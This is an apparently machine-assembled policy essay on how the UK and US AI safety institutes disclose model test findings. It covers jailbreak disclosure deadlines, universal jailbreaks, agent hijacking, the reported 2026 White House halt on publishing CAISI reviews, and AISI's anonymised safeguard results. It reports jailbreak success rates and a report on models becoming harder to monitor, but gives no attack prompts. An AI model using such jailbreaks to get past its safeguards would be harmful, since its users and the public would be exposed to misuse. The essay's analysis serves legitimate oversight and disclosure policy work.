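5. On 20 May AISI publishes the method, both success rates and the date of the repair. Had the company done nothing, AISI would have published on 31 May.

The last 30 days matter less for a chatbot than for ordinary software, because the company runs the chatbot on its own servers and can update it for everyone at once.

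### Where AI models fit badly

The first difficulty comes at the fourth step. A programmer can often trace a software bug to particular lines of code, but training data shapes a model's behaviour, and CSET notes that a model's vulnerabilities are often harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit. After a repair, the original prompt might stop working while a reworded version still gets answers to 15 of the questions, so the flaw would not be fixed. Anthropic had to restructure its safeguards to deal with one of the government testers' jailbreaks. An institute would do better to publish the attack's success rate before and after the repair than to declare the flaw open or closed.

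A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks of models offered online "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". If AISI told only the first company, the others' customers would stay exposed. If it told all of them, a leak would be more likely, and the slowest company would hold up publication. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that developers disclose such risks to one another. A government institute could be the go-between, since it already tests models from competing companies.

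In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *From bugs to bypasses*, a post on adapting software disclosure to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies welcomed companies' programmes for rewarding people who report bypasses. They left open how to handle attacks that transfer between models, how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use, and how public the programmes should be.

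Dangerous capabilities are the findings least suited to a 90-day disclosure deadline. A model that can write a working exploit has not malfunctioned, and the company may have spent a great deal of money making it good at programming. The company can restrict who uses the model or add filters, but there may be no defect to repair. Publishing a capability score also gives attackers no method, though it does show them which model to use.

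Agent hijacking and chatbot jailbreaks also harm different people. When an attacker hijacks an agent, the user suffers, and a warning lets the user switch the agent off. When a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot to plan a poisoning, the victim has probably never used the chatbot and couldn't use the jailbreak prompt to protect themselves. Project Zero's rule of publishing full details at the deadline would be hard to defend in that case.

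### How much silence the repair argument supports

The need for repair justifies delaying disclosure. It also justifies withholding a working attack, for much longer than 90 days if the attack still works and could help someone build a weapon. An institute can do both without hiding that it found something.

It is less clear whether to publish a flaw's severity before its full details. Anthropic reports flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software and keeps a public ledger of them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 that had been patched. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's details, so that readers can check later that nobody has altered them. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, the ledger shows its severity but hides the project's name until the disclosure period ends. Project Zero instead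 names the product and leaves out the severity.

Neither precedent supports telling attackers immediately that a particular product has a critical flaw. An institute could reasonably withhold the severity while the company works on a repair. That reason for silence ends once the flaw is fixed, as OpenAI itself showed when it published the success rate of CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent after fixing the flaws.

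The argument is even weaker for hiding that a finding exists. Everyone in the field assumes that every large model has jailbreaks, so an attacker would learn almost nothing from a published line with a name and a date. The public, however, could use that line to check later whether the promised details ever appeared.

An unrepaired flaw is what a developer would most like to keep private and what users most need to know about. Announcing it tells attackers that the flaw is still there. But if an institute stays quiet until a flaw is fixed, the companies that take longest to fix their models are shielded from publicity the longest. It would be a reasonable compromise for the institute to announce that a serious weakness remains but withhold the prompt that exploits it.

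Companies can miss even the disclosure deadlines they set themselves. In mid-2026 the security firm VulnCheck found 10 entries in Anthropic's ledger that had passed the 90-day limit without publication. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the limit to 30 days for the most serious and 45 days for others. These limits apply to other people's software, while a separate policy generally governs flaws that outside researchers report in Anthropic's own products.

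The remaining reason not to publish is the fear of losing a company's cooperation, but that fear could excuse silence about anything the company dislikes, including flaws it repaired long ago. Project Zero has less to fear because it can usually get the software it tests without the vendor's help. By contrast, if an institute threatened to publish on day 90, the company might stop giving it early models to test.

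### Whether Chinese developers were told first

There is no public evidence that the institutes told any Chinese developer about their findings before publishing them. The report on GLM-5.2, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 and the press release on DeepSeek mention no advance notice and include no reply from the developer. CAISI lists its own tests and Z.ai's published results as sources for the GLM-5.2 report. It took the special mathematics prompt from a public web page, so its use of the prompt does not suggest contact with Z.ai. The institutes may still have notified developers privately. In 2024, by contrast, the two institutes said publicly that they had given Anthropic their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before publication.

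The long delay in publishing the DeepSeek results doesn't seem to have been for repairs either. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that the American institute had tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. The official wants assessments of Chinese models published within days, which makes sense if their purpose is to warn people.

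Testers can reasonably skip private notice when a model's weights are already public. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tells developers about flaws they can patch and shares unpatchable ones, such as those in released weights, more widely (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, *Security Stress Test*, 2026). CAISI relied largely on attacks that were already public when it tested GLM-5.2, so delaying publication would have kept little from attackers.

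Chinese developers could have used a warning, because they can add filters to their own online services and they train new versions. Kimi K3 is the clearest case. Its weights were not yet out when UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment, so Moonshot could still have strengthened its safeguards or postponed the release. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights. The assessment revealed no attack method, though, so publishing it at once did little harm.

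Officials might also worry that telling a Chinese company means telling the Chinese state. Rules from 2021 require makers of network products in China to report security flaws to the government within two days, though it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts. The worry seems small for an open model, since Chinese agencies can download the weights and attack them without help. Chinese firms also take part in ordinary software disclosure. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) counted 2,099 flaws in their products that were published in the year to September 2026, and 94% of these were in the American national database.

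In software, the choice between private repair and public disclosure usually depends on who can repair the flaw. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* welcomed Britain's policy on flaws that its own agencies find, and argued that governments should normally tell any vendor "capable of fixing" them. By that standard, OpenAI's gpt-oss should be treated like GLM-5.2, because anyone can download either model, but CAISI has never published a separate evaluation of gpt-oss.

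## The June 2026 order to stop publishing American model reviews

Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials directed CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the models it tests. If so, CAISI could no longer choose between having problems repaired privately and disclosing them publicly. The instruction came during a long argument within the administration over who should evaluate frontier models. The evidence for the surrounding events varies considerably in quality.

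| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Collin Burns loses the job of CAISI director within days of starting | Commerce Department on the change; anonymous sources on the reason |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Official text |
| 9 June | The Journal reports the halt to publication | Anonymous sources |
| 20 July | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigns | Commerce Department, on the record |
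| 3 August | The White House says its testing framework is complete, but does not release it | Unnamed White House official |
| 24 September | Politico reports a request to keep new models from AISI | Anonymous sources; a British official then confirmed the report |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that Washington has reversed the request | One newspaper |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports an informal line from CAISI's staff to the White House | Two anonymous former officials |

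### A director for four days

Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started at CAISI on Monday 20 April and was out by Thursday. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's account that it picked Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that the White House had forced Burns out because of the connection with Anthropic, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

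Both versions could be true if the department changed direction because the White House told it to. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Conflict of interest is also a legitimate reason to keep a recent Anthropic employee from running the body that tests Anthropic's models, but officials worried about that would normally raise it before the person started work. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Post as reporting that the White House removed Burns after realising where Burns had worked.

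Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. When the resignation became public, a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. The department had not mentioned this in April, when its spokesman praised the "scientific leadership" Fall would bring. At the time of the resignation, it expected to announce a successor within weeks, but in November the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, was still doing Fall's job as well as his own.

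The Burns affair shows that the White House was willing to intervene directly in a small technical office. It is weak evidence about publication, because there is no sign that Burns planned to publish more than Fall did. But the centre's director in June was on a short appointment and was poorly placed to resist a White House instruction.

### What Executive Order 14409 gave to the security agencies

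Trump had promised on the first day of his term to free AI from government constraints. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did much to change the administration's position, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Next Web reports that the model found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies, rather than a civilian standards body, should examine such models before release. Commerce officials wanted to keep the work. One person called the dispute a "knife fight", according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, published in the Post that May.

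The order that the White House issued on 2 June gave the security side most of what it wanted. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop "a classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models meet it. The three agencies consult NIST and several other bodies about the design, but the order does not list NIST among those the NSA director consults about whether a model is covered.

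The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model. The company can also help choose those partners. The government's access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

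Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, notes in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that CAISI's small part in the order surprised some observers. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations. Horizon adds that the NSA's AI Security Center already worked with CAISI on evaluations, so CAISI's staff could continue testing even if the NSA made the decisions.

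The order does not mention CAISI or tell anyone to stop publishing. It applies the word "classified" only to a process for measuring cyber capabilities, and the agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An official could cite the order to withhold a model's score on building exploits. It would be a poor reason to withhold a report on how easily attackers can hijack an American company's agent, because that is a weakness in a product, not an offensive capability.

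### The reported halt

The Journal's story appeared a week after Trump signed the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of it, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The sources said one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

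The Journal attributed its story to "multiple people familiar with the matter", according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). The White House did not deny the story. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". That would be a strange reply to a false report, but it does not confirm the story. In July, Transformer stated as fact that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, but it may have relied on the Journal.

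Cairncross does not run the Commerce Department, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick or someone working for him presumably went along with the instruction. The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but nine days later Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between the two. The Journal's sources said that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If they were right, rivalry may have contributed to the halt along with security concerns, because an office that publishes respected reports is harder to push aside.

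### What CAISI stopped publishing

Press accounts describe the halt in general terms. Gizmodo refers to reports on "AI model reviews" and Hsiao to reports on the capabilities of leading models, and neither limits the halt to American models. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story with a broader claim under the headline, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The story itself refers more narrowly to reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing.

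The centre has kept publishing since June, so the broad version of the claim is wrong. NIST's list of its publications includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 from July and of GLM-5.3 from September. Under its newest name, the centre has also issued advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI systems. A draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

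When the Journal's story appeared, CAISI had published no stand-alone report on an American model since it was renamed a year earlier. The June instruction therefore can't explain why CAISI published none in that first year; at most, the instruction turned an existing habit into a rule.

The officials may have exempted reports on Chinese models from the start, or they may have stopped all reports and then allowed exceptions. CAISI published no assessment of any model between 1 May and 17 July, which would fit a general halt. But it had earlier gone 20 weeks between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro without any order to stop. A general pause is unlikely to have just expired, because CAISI published the July reports before the government had finished the framework.

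The instruction may still have prevented some publications, since CAISI had just signed agreements with three more American companies and might have planned to publish some of the results. Gizmodo's account mentions no finished report that officials blocked. The companies had not promised the public any reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

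Some results for American models also came out after the halt. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 scored Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by name, including on how well each could build exploits. The order's classified process is meant to produce this kind of information. Officials either did not notice the scores or did not object to them in a report about a Chinese company.

### A framework that is unclassified and unpublished

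The White House said on 3 August that it had met the 1 August deadline for the testing framework, but it would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. It also notes that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official responded that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

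On 4 August officials met a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), citing people familiar with the meeting, reports that officials also told them the text would stay private. The officials planned a public event that month to promote the framework. More than five weeks after the meeting, CBS News found that the White House had still not released the framework.

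Withholding the framework is harder to justify than withholding test results. The framework should set out how a company asks for a review, how long the review takes, how the government protects the company's secrets and who else gets early access, and none of that need include a method of attack. Semafor found that people in the industry expected the secrecy to weaken the scheme, because a company that has not seen the terms has little reason to volunteer.

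Outsiders also can't tell whether the framework deals with publication. It might let CAISI publish a summary once a model is on sale, or forbid the government to say anything without the developer's consent. The order mentions nondisclosure requirements, so some restriction is likely, but they could protect a company's source code and still let the government publish how the model behaved.

### The security case for silence

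The White House has not publicly explained the halt. The Journal linked it to growing fear that people could misuse Mythos and similar models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The order says advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" that agencies need to handle together. These concerns can support a good argument for caution, though officials have not made it in full.

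The case for the order starts from how much more capable the models have become. In 2024 the two institutes could announce that jailbreaks routinely beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, and the announcement gave criminals little help because the model solved only about a third of the apprentice-level hacking tasks in the British tests. A jailbreak is far more useful to criminals when the model finds flaws in every major operating system. Repeated reports would also show a foreign intelligence service which American model was most worth stealing.

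Publishing reviews can also expose the tests. A realistic test for a model as strong as Mythos might use unpatched software flaws or draw on what the NSA knows about how foreign states break into networks. Detailed results could reveal some of this information. Published tests can end up in training data, a problem that CAISI's private benchmarks avoid.

The case is strongest for a short pause. In June the agencies had not yet decided which measurements to classify, and nobody can take back a published report, so it was reasonable to hold reports for 60 days while they decided. But the agencies finished in August, and no stand-alone report on an American model has appeared since. The government could say that it is still carrying out the order, but it has announced no end date, which makes the pause hard to tell apart from a ban.

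The argument also covers only part of what CAISI measures. Like the need for private repair, it gives little reason to hide flaws that a company has already fixed. And it fits poorly with the July report, which includes scores for how well Mythos Preview builds exploits in a table about GLM-5.2. If those scores help an enemy, publishing them there does the same harm as publishing them in a review of Mythos Preview.

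### The case against it

Critics have focused on the power that secret testing gives the administration. On 12 June, three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. Later that month, the offices of Cairncross and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, and in July the administration approved a wide release.

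*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues that these steps amount to licensing, whatever the order says. It accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos, but objects that outsiders cannot tell a justified restriction from a vindictive one, citing the administration's long feud with Anthropic. It also speculates that the White House could give one political party early access to a model and refuse the other, but offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

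The article is mostly about the missing rules, but its reasoning also applies to test results. If CAISI had published a short report on Mythos and Fable before the export controls, leaving out the attack methods, readers could have compared the danger it described with the government's response, and asked why a rival with similar scores stayed on sale. Without such a report, Anthropic, its competitors and the public have to trust the government's account of the danger.

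Others doubt that the agencies now in charge can do the work. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's oversight of AI. Horizon's survey partly supports this, since CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary review can miss dangers if big developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. The public would have trouble spotting these failures while the framework and the results are private.

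Some Republicans also objected. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a June letter in which the senator accepts the security concerns but asks CAISI to publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers. His wording allows some secrecy but keeps publication as the default, unlike the reported halt.

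### An informal line to the White House

By November the White House's influence over the centre had reportedly become more regular. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that conversations about this were continuing. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, and instead sent a statement about its new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned.

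Critics fear that the arrangement will mute CAISI's findings, but there is a serious argument that it could help the institute. CAISI's tests of Mythos and Fable hardly affected the decision to take the models offline. According to Transformer, that decision resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president. An office that reported to one of those people might at least have had its results read. It might also recruit staff, win arguments with larger agencies and get funding more easily.

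Britain's experience is somewhat encouraging, because AISI has kept publishing while its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Transformer thinks AISI has more influence across government than CAISI. But Leung's post is publicly known, while CAISI's new reporting line is informal. If a White House aide asks CAISI to soften a sentence in a draft, there may be no record of who asked or why.

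The hope of more money is weaker, because Congress decides most of CAISI's funding. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funds at about $15 million, from the $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The bill to expand the centre was limited to $20 million a year by a House spending ceiling. The White House could ask Congress for more or find another loan, but a closer relationship does not by itself raise the budget.

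### Whether the framework keeps models from Britain

The hidden framework also matters to foreign governments. The order gives Washington up to 30 days with a covered model before "other trusted partners" see it. It does not mention foreign testing or say whether an allied government can be such a partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, describes the arrangement as exclusive American access to a preview of the model. It argues that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving from open politics into national security.

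If American reviewers get a model first, AISI could lose the chance to test it before release, even without a ban. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 31 March. If the American review takes the full 30 days and AISI has to wait for it to end, AISI gets the model on the same day as the public. The company could delay the launch to give AISI a few weeks, but its competitors might release something better in the meantime.

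Something like this seems to have happened in September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes Politico's report that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the reason was "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly connects the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September.

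The official's claim about a standing policy is hard to check. OpenAI published AISI's test results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day it released the model. American testers may have finished early enough to leave AISI some time, which would fit AISI's complaint that it had too little. Or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but probably not because of a dispute with AISI, since it had limited the model to American organisations and said it was working with the government to widen access.

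The Telegraph reported that the administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary of that report published on 12 October, said that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The reversal is therefore less well supported than the original request, for which a British official was a source.

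A day later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments among the matters that the unreleased framework leaves unsettled. The Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn a request, but this doesn't show what the framework says. The framework might forbid early access for foreign institutes, allow it after the American review, or not address it. Officials could also repeat the request for the next model.

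This means AISI has to keep the American government happy as well as its own. In September the developers' goodwill might not have been enough, because a company willing to help AISI would have had to refuse a request from the White House. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) said in November that AISI's way of working, which centres on seeing models before release, "has been under threat".

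## Anonymised and aggregated results from the British institute

For most of its first two years, AISI published its results without naming the models. It told developers what it had found, but its public reports labelled models by colour or letter, or gave only trend lines. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were the main exceptions.

The UK government had promised in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that the institute would "make its work available to the world", but by February 2024 the policy was narrower. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) promised to publish "a select portion" of the results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

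### Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow

AISI published its first test results on 20 May 2024, before an international AI summit in Seoul. Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* called the institute the first government-backed organisation in the world to do so. AISI (2024) tested five language models from "major labs" that were already in public use, and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

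The models could solve simple hacking puzzles. AISI gave them 83 public puzzles meant for high-school students, 12 meant for university students, and 10 that its experts wrote so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The best models solved more than half of the school puzzles and struggled with the university ones. On over 600 private questions about biology and chemistry, most models did about as well as human experts. Purple and Blue completed 20 to 40% of software tasks that take a person less than an hour, and none of the longer ones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks.

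The models did worst on safeguards. When AISI used fairly basic jailbreaks, Red, Purple, Blue and Green each answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. Green also answered up to 28% of AISI's private harmful questions without a jailbreak.

Each model kept the same colour throughout, so a reader can combine the results for Green. It was slightly weaker than human experts at science, poor at working alone, and unusually willing to help with harmful requests. This would have been a useful warning to Green's users, but they couldn't know which model it was. AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders didn't know the models' names, or whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

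Computer Weekly quotes a request, also from May 2024, in which the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings, and say whether any developer had declined to make changes. The committee also wanted the government to name any company that had refused access. The committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) contains the government's reply, published that January. According to the law firm Wiggin, the government promised to give AISI a statutory basis and said it was still working on access agreements with developers.

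A year later, ministers still wouldn't give a list. An MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the junior minister Kanishka Narayan answers that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". But AISI had already made the answer public for Anthropic seven weeks earlier, in a post on its own blog about testing three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

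### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI reported testing 16 models in its first year. In October 2025, Narayan told Parliament that the total had passed 30 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Two months later, AISI published an overview of all this work. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that before this overview it had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies.

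AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Its topics are hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous work, loss of human control, safeguards, and effects on society such as political persuasion and emotional dependence.

In most of the tests, each model attempted each task ten times. AISI calculated each model's success rate on each task and averaged those rates to get the model's score. Many of the charts show only the best score to date, so the line rises only when a new model beats all earlier ones.

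| Measure | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks completed | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Length of hacking task a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Software tasks of at least an hour completed | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |
| Simplified self-replication tasks completed | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

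The biology figures are relative to the experts' score, which was 38% on these very hard questions. A model 60% above the experts therefore scored about 61%.

Some of the hacking results are already out of date. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026 it wrote that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The Trends Report also found that models still struggled with attacks that require success at several stages. It showed results for only the first three of nine stages in one simulated network, and success was already rare at the second. Within five months of the report, two models had completed an entire simulated attack.

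The report put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using other organisations' data on general ability. AISI's own study in July 2026 found a similar gap for hacking. AISI said it aimed to publish the report regularly, but its blog listed no second edition by late October 2026.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

A line that tracks the best score works well for dangerous capabilities, since a government preparing for attacks needs to know what the strongest model can do. But it works poorly for safeguards, because a criminal will look for the most weakly protected model that is good enough for the job, and that model never appears on the line.

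AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Its main comparison of safeguards is between "Model A" and "Model B", which were released six months apart and tested with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break Model A with a publicly known weakness, while Model B took over seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort.

AISI presents this as evidence of progress, at least for some systems. But readers can't tell whether one company made both models. If so, it greatly improved its safeguards in six months. If a careless company made Model A and a careful one made Model B, much of the difference may have existed all along. AISI acknowledges that protection was uneven. Some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and a model that was hard to jailbreak on biology could be easy to jailbreak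 on other subjects.

AISI also found that more capable models were not much harder to attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The biggest factors were how much effort a company put into its defences and which products it chose to protect. This is probably the best argument in the report for naming the companies, because a company can change those choices if customers or politicians complain.

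In an appendix AISI writes, "We do not label specific models or companies," but this applies only to its test results. Elsewhere it names Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and Deliberative Alignment, an OpenAI training method, as examples of the techniques behind the improvement in safeguards. It doesn't name the companies whose recent systems failed to resist basic jailbreaks.

### AISI's reasons and how far they go

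AISI's February 2024 policy says that the goal of its tests is "not to designate any system as 'safe'" and that developers are responsible for their own release decisions. Its October 2024 *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds that the science is too young for certification. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body critical of AISI's approach, agrees that the science is limited. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports the research body's view that such evaluations can't establish whether a product is safe in real conditions, and that developers can game them.

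AISI can name a model and still refuse to certify it, as it did in the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month after *Early lessons*. A company with a good result would still be tempted to advertise it.

A stronger reason for not naming models is that AISI doesn't test them all equally hard, so their results aren't directly comparable. AISI describes three levels of testing, from automated checks that take a few days to expert work lasting several weeks, and says the more intensive levels are for models with worrying early results. In May 2024 it also used a different jailbreak on each model. A ranking based on such tests could make a company's model look worse because AISI had attacked it hardest. AISI writes that the Trends Report is not meant to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Uneven testing is an argument against rankings, but it doesn't rule out a report on a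 single named model that explains how hard the testers tried.

Confidentiality could be another reason to anonymise results. Companies show AISI unreleased products and private information about them, and AISI uses code names for the main companies and for each pre-release test to prevent leaks. But a launch date is a commercial secret only until the launch. The five models in the May 2024 results were already public, and those in the Trends Report had been out for at least six weeks when it appeared.

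AISI still uses code names in some publications. On 2 December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its pre-deployment testing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), notes that AISI names several models in the report but calls the newest one only DERWENT and doesn't disclose who made it. If DERWENT is unreleased, the code name is sensible, provided AISI identifies the model once it is released.

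The security argument mostly concerns methods. AISI keeps the details of its tests confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, and it withholds information about high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It could do both and still name the models. Naming the weakest model might send criminals to it, but this risk is easy to exaggerate when the weakness is publicly known. An expert who spent ten minutes on each chatbot, the figure for Model A, could try five in under an hour.

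AISI's own argument for independent testing is also a reason to name models. In *Early lessons*, it argues that independent testers can verify companies' safety claims and so support public confidence, but the public can't check a company's claim against a result for "Model B". AISI's published reasons for anonymity don't mention a fear of losing access, though *Early lessons* explains how much AISI needs from the companies, including versions of models without safeguards and regular discussions with their technical staff.

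### Five unnamed models

Suppose AISI measures how long its experts need to jailbreak five models from five companies, and publishes the results without names:

| Model | Released | Time to jailbreak | Longest time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | January | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| W | March | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| X | May | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Y | July | 10 minutes | 7 hours |
| Z | September | 10 hours | 10 hours |

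The time the best safeguards lasted rose 15-fold in eight months, from 40 minutes to 10 hours. Z lasted 60 times as long as Y, an even larger difference. The median is two hours, but X and Z pull the mean up to nearly four. A minister can conclude from these results that strong protection is possible, that at least one company has not provided it, and that a minimum standard might be worth considering.

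The minister would learn less if AISI published only the last column, which omits Y. The result of comparing two models depends heavily on which two are chosen. Safeguards get 42 times worse from X to Y and improve 60-fold in two months from Y to Z.

Suppose a college is choosing between two of these products for its students. It knows that both are among the five, but not which letters they are. Four of the ten possible pairs include Y, so there is a 40% chance that one of the two products is the ten-minute model. The college can't tell which one, so its chance of picking the better-protected product is one in two, the same as before AISI published anything.

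The maker of Y faces little public pressure from the table. Because the table doesn't name the company, journalists can't ask it for an explanation, customers don't know to leave, and suspicion falls equally on the other four companies. AISI will have told the company about the problem privately, and the company may fix it. But a fix costs money and may annoy legitimate users whose requests the new filters block, and the company won't get public credit for it.

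If its agreement with AISI allows it, the maker of Z could announce that its model was the one that lasted 10 hours. The maker of X would then have a reason to do the same, and so on down the table until only Y's maker had said nothing. But the companies with the best results would have to go first, and they may not want to advertise that an expert can break their model in a working day.

### Guessing the names

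Anonymity also works less well against readers who follow the industry. If only one of the five companies released a model in July, these readers know which company made Y.

Readers can guess at the models in the Trends Report in the same way. Its charts date each model by its first release, so a reader can compare a step in a best-so-far line with public release dates. AISI tested later versions of some older models, however, so the scores and dates don't always correspond. One chart uses SWE-bench, a public software test on which companies publish their own scores. Another, on persuasion, plots companies' models by the computing power used to train them, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI, and a reader could look for Epoch's figures on the chart.

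The models that AISI identified only by colour in 2024 could also have been unmasked. Most of the hacking puzzles were public, and so was one of the two sets of harmful questions. A researcher could have run them on a few likely models and looked for one with results similar to Green's. The scores wouldn't have matched exactly, because AISI used its own software and jailbreaks.

Rival companies, researchers and skilled attackers are therefore better placed than the college to work out the names. Wrong guesses can also damage a company that did nothing wrong, and AISI can't correct them without narrowing the list of possible names.

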